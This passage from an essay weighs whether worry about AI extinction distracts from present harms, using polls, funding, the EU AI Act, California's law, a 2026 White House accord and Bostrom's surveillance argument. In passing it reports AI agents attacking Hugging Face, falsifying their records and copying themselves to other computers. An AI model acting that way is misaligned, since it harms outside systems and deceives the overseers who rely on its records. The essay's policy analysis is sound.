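Poll results depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, more than twice the share who called extinction a high risk in the other polls. Both figures could be right, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might be very concerned about it without calling the risk high. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, people were much more worried about AI "being used by people to do harm to others", according to Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university.

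The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, has tested which warnings would get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

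This method ranks messages only against each other, so it can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. A single message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, also lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. No message mentioned elections, surveillance or any other threat to democracy, so the test can't show whether people find those dangers more compelling than extinction. The survey took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation led the evening news to cover the risk of extinction.

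Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and Britain's AI safety summit that autumn. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Since so few people looked up AI extinction, the subject probably didn't take up much of the public's attention.

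Trippenbach and colleagues recommend almost the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis describes. They believe AI could cause human extinction, and they want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because that will create demand for laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. This could help both causes. But parents who joined a campaign to protect their children from chatbots might feel misled if its organisers used their support to seek rules about superintelligence.

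Most Americans seem to want something done about AI without first choosing between the two dangers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people would rather slow its development than stop it.

### Have money, experts and political time moved?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and his colleagues reconstruct how talk of extinction might distract people from AI's present harms. Such talk is supposed to bring AI more hype and investment, and to let technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves. It also supposedly helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened,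 whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT had just become a huge success, which explains both the investment and much of the alarm. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so do executives in many industries that nobody considers an extinction threat. The evidence about politicians goes against the hypothesis. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. We would expect the opposite if fear of extinction had taken over the state's politics.

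President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which suggests that people worried about either danger have more to fear from opponents of regulation than from each other.

These examples show that politicians went on dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and his colleagues also accept some real trade-offs. Removing racist text from a model's training data helps with discrimination but may do nothing about loss of control, so a developer with a limited budget would have to choose between them.

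Charitable funding doesn't obviously support the hypothesis either. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant was less than half that. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations plan grants months ahead, and a few grants are weak evidence of how much funding the field received overall, and weaker evidence of which problems young researchers chose to study.

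Whether concern about one danger takes resources from the other depends on whether it also increases the total. Suppose a regulator has 20 specialists who examine welfare and policing software. If a new minister moves 10 of them to testing AI for bioweapons risks, the work on welfare and policing suffers. If fear of bioweapons instead persuades parliament to pay for 20 more specialists, the original 20 can continue their work. To test properly whether one concern displaces the other, researchers would need the budgets and staff lists of many such regulators over several years.

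The British government's AI institute comes closest to a real case of a public body dropping one concern. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. But the government gave national security and crime as its reasons, and criminals already cause half of the harms on the new list, so fear of extinction wasn't obviously the reason for the change.

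### What the new laws cover

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains separate rules for the two dangers. One set bans particular uses of AI, and the other applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how people use the models.

| | Prohibited practices | Duties for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rule | How someone uses it | Its capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations |
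| What the rule covers | Social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting crimes from personality alone, scraping faces from the internet to build databases, most live facial recognition by police in public | Testing the model, reducing "systemic risks", reporting serious incidents, protecting the model from theft |
| In effect from | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

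The bans mostly protect civil liberties. A city that scored residents on good behaviour and used the scores to refuse them housing would break the law even if its software were very simple. The duties for capable models are closer to Hinton's worries. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last includes manipulation of large populations, so a rule designed for catastrophes also covers a threat to elections.

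The Act has gaps in its protection against both dangers. Police may still scan faces in public to look for a missing person, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find someone suspected of a serious crime, normally with approval from a court or another independent authority. The military exemption that Hinton has pointed out also covers national security, so the Act does not apply where a government's power over people is greatest and a loss of control over AI might do the most damage.

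The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public. That December it accepted exceptions to the ban, in negotiations that also settled the rules for the most capable models. Nobody has shown that it gave up the complete ban to get those rules. The negotiators presumably know whether they made such a trade, which would be much better evidence of distraction than an opinion survey.

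The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an international convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must stop AI from undermining democratic processes, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely. They must also consider a moratorium or ban on uses incompatible with human rights or democracy. The convention has no rules aimed specifically at superintelligence, and each country can decide how far to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies. The convention also excludes national defence, so it would have been little help in the dispute over Claude and the Pentagon.

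California's law concentrates on the other danger. A year after vetoing a stricter bill about the same sort of risk, Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger, and they can't punish certain employees for reporting dangers. Under the law as enacted, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have qualified on that ground, but the agents' efforts to falsify their records might have qualified on another.

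The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even narrower, and no one can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed it voluntarily. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an external auditor will check that these controls work, and both will report to a committee of the board. None of the four promises mentions surveillance, elections or discrimination.

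Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. The signatories will meet regularly to write their own safety standards, whereas 86 percent of people in the Quinnipiac University poll wanted independent ones. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". This is close to what critics of extinction talk predicted, since the most powerful companies are supervising themselves against the most dramatic risks and the accord leaves out present harms. But fear of extinction isn't the only possible explanation for the accord. The summer's break-ins had frightened people too, and Trump, who signed it, has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

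Some proposals concern superintelligence alone. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit the development of superintelligent systems (UnHerd, 2026). It would not address face recognition or false debts. It would take up some parliamentary time, though a short bill might take less than adding the subject to a larger one.

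### Measures that help with both

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that anyone regulating AI must address both kinds of risk, and that concentrating on one would be like working with a hand tied behind your back. Decisions made now also limit what people can choose later. An inspectorate that learns to examine today's welfare software will already have legal powers and trained staff if more dangerous systems arrive.

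Independent audits are probably the best example, because auditors, like the inspectors of Hinton's proposed regulator, could test a model for both kinds of danger. With full access, they might uncover a secret loyalty, which would help guard against both a coup and a machine takeover. However, auditors usually find only what they were asked to look for. A team testing whether a model can help make chemical weapons won't notice that it treats foreign citizens' benefit claims as suspicious, as the Dutch tax authority's model did.

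Incident reporting works in a similar way. Airlines and their staff report near misses as well as crashes, so investigators can find a fault before it kills anyone. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an outside body receiving reports from several companies might have recognised the pattern. If a police force had to report every false facial-recognition match, the public could judge the software before the next wrongful arrest.

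Whistleblowers matter because employees often learn about a danger years before a court does. Swoboda and his colleagues recount that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning the authorities about risks. Colleen Taylor, an employee of Australia's welfare agency, warned her superiors about Robodebt in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. A law that protected anyone who reported serious or unlawful harm from AI would cover both cases. California's protections mainly cover employees who deal with catastrophic risks, so they would do little for someone in Taylor's position.

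All three measures can therefore serve both aims, but only if legislators write them broadly. The drawback of broad rules is that auditors need more time to check for ten dangers than for three, and an office that receives thousands of reports about minor errors may overlook the one about an agent copying itself to another computer. One reporting system with different deadlines for different harms might be a workable compromise.

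### Could preventing extinction cost people their freedom?

A more serious conflict arises if preventing a catastrophe requires controlling what everyone does. Nick Bostrom explored this in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them by microwaving sand, without needing scarce uranium.

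Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually draw a black ball, and that this will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world becomes much better at policing and cooperation. Ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose the black ball is a weapon that one person in a million would use. In a world of 8.3 billion people that is 8,300 people, and police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 83. Police would have to stop about 99.99 percent to bring the expected number of attacks below one.

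In Bostrom's illustration of what that might take, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that recorded all the time. AI would analyse the recordings and alert an official if someone seemed to be making a weapon. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government could abuse it, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should build this system. But his argument implies that if a black ball were drawn, people might have to choose between total surveillance and ruin.

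Whether AI forces that choice depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. Today the most advanced models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, so a government can supervise a few companies and leave everyone else alone. But training might become much cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a $1 billion model would cost about $1 million after ten years. Governments would then have to supervise thousands of organisations, and the rules would come much closer to the restrictions on publishing and downloading that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

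The American investor Peter Thiel thinks the danger to freedom is already here. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, he imagined a tyrant who takes over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and promising safety. According to an essay in *New Humanist*, he called a 2024 report on "compute governance" (monitoring the computing power used to train advanced models) a blueprint for totalitarianism that could end with the monitoring of every keystroke on every computer.

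Thiel was wrong about what the report proposed. It focused on large data centres, where a government can count the chips without reading what anyone types at home. Thiel also has investments in AI companies, including Palantir, whose software helps governments analyse data about people, so he isn't an obvious defender of privacy. But the report itself acknowledged that such monitoring could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". An agency that knows who is using a lot of computing power could also discover that an opposition newspaper was training its own model.

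The New Humanist essay makes a better case than Thiel does because it takes both dangers seriously. It argues that frightened democracies give their governments emergency powers, and that the laws granting those powers stay in force after the fear has passed. People who think extinction is near may treat preventing it as a sacred duty and see court review or public debate as dispensable. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and others called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly", and acting swiftly usually leaves less time for objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that if international regulation fails, the United States should consider bombing rogue data centres.

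The American response to terrorism is a precedent. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, a programme that stayed secret until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. An official oversight board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The section had an expiry date, though, and when it came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

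The comparison exaggerates what fear of AI has done so far. California's law requires companies to publish documents, and the White House accord requires nothing. The New Humanist essay's examples of overreach are mostly warnings about a future panic, and it also warns of the opposite failure, in which lobbyists weaken rules that people need. But the expiry date is worth copying, and the essay mainly criticizes the EU's AI Act for lacking one. A parliament could give an agency the power to shut down a dangerous training run within hours, make it justify the decision to a court within days, and let the power lapse after three years unless legislators renewed it.

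The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this with a hospital, which admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse. On this view, the burden falls on people who dismiss the risk of extinction. But Price contrasts the hospital with criminal justice, where the burden falls on the prosecution because punishing an innocent person is so bad. A proposal to monitor citizens is more like the criminal case.

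Price's principle also applies to tyranny. If a permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, then a small chance that a safety measure leads to one deserves the same attention as a small chance that an AI system escapes. The principle is a good reason to investigate both risks, but it can't by itself justify a restriction meant to reduce one of them.

Safety rules could also help the companies they are supposed to restrain, as LeCun fears. A licence that costs $10 million a year would be trivial for Google but would put most newcomers out of business, and companies that agreed to slow down together might also agree to keep prices up. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, as California does by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI's lobbying against California's 2024 bill is also hard to explain if such rules favour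 large companies. But a company can want one rule and oppose another, so each proposal needs to be examined separately.

Governments could also abuse the power to license AI companies. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon punished it by cutting it off from military contracts, but the company could still sell Claude to everyone else. If Anthropic had needed a federal licence to operate, the government could have threatened its whole business. If a state put all advanced AI into one secure project to prevent accidents, whoever ran the project would have the means to attempt a coup.

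Supporters of regulation reply that doing nothing also puts freedom at risk. If agents caused the kind of AI Chernobyl that Hinton predicts, perhaps a week without electricity, a frightened legislature might pass something far harsher in 45 days than it would after two years of debate. Modest rules passed in advance could make both the accident and the overreaction less likely. This is a reasonable argument for audits and incident reports, which restrict very few people, but a poor one for freedom tags, which would take away in advance most of the freedom that an overreaction might threaten.
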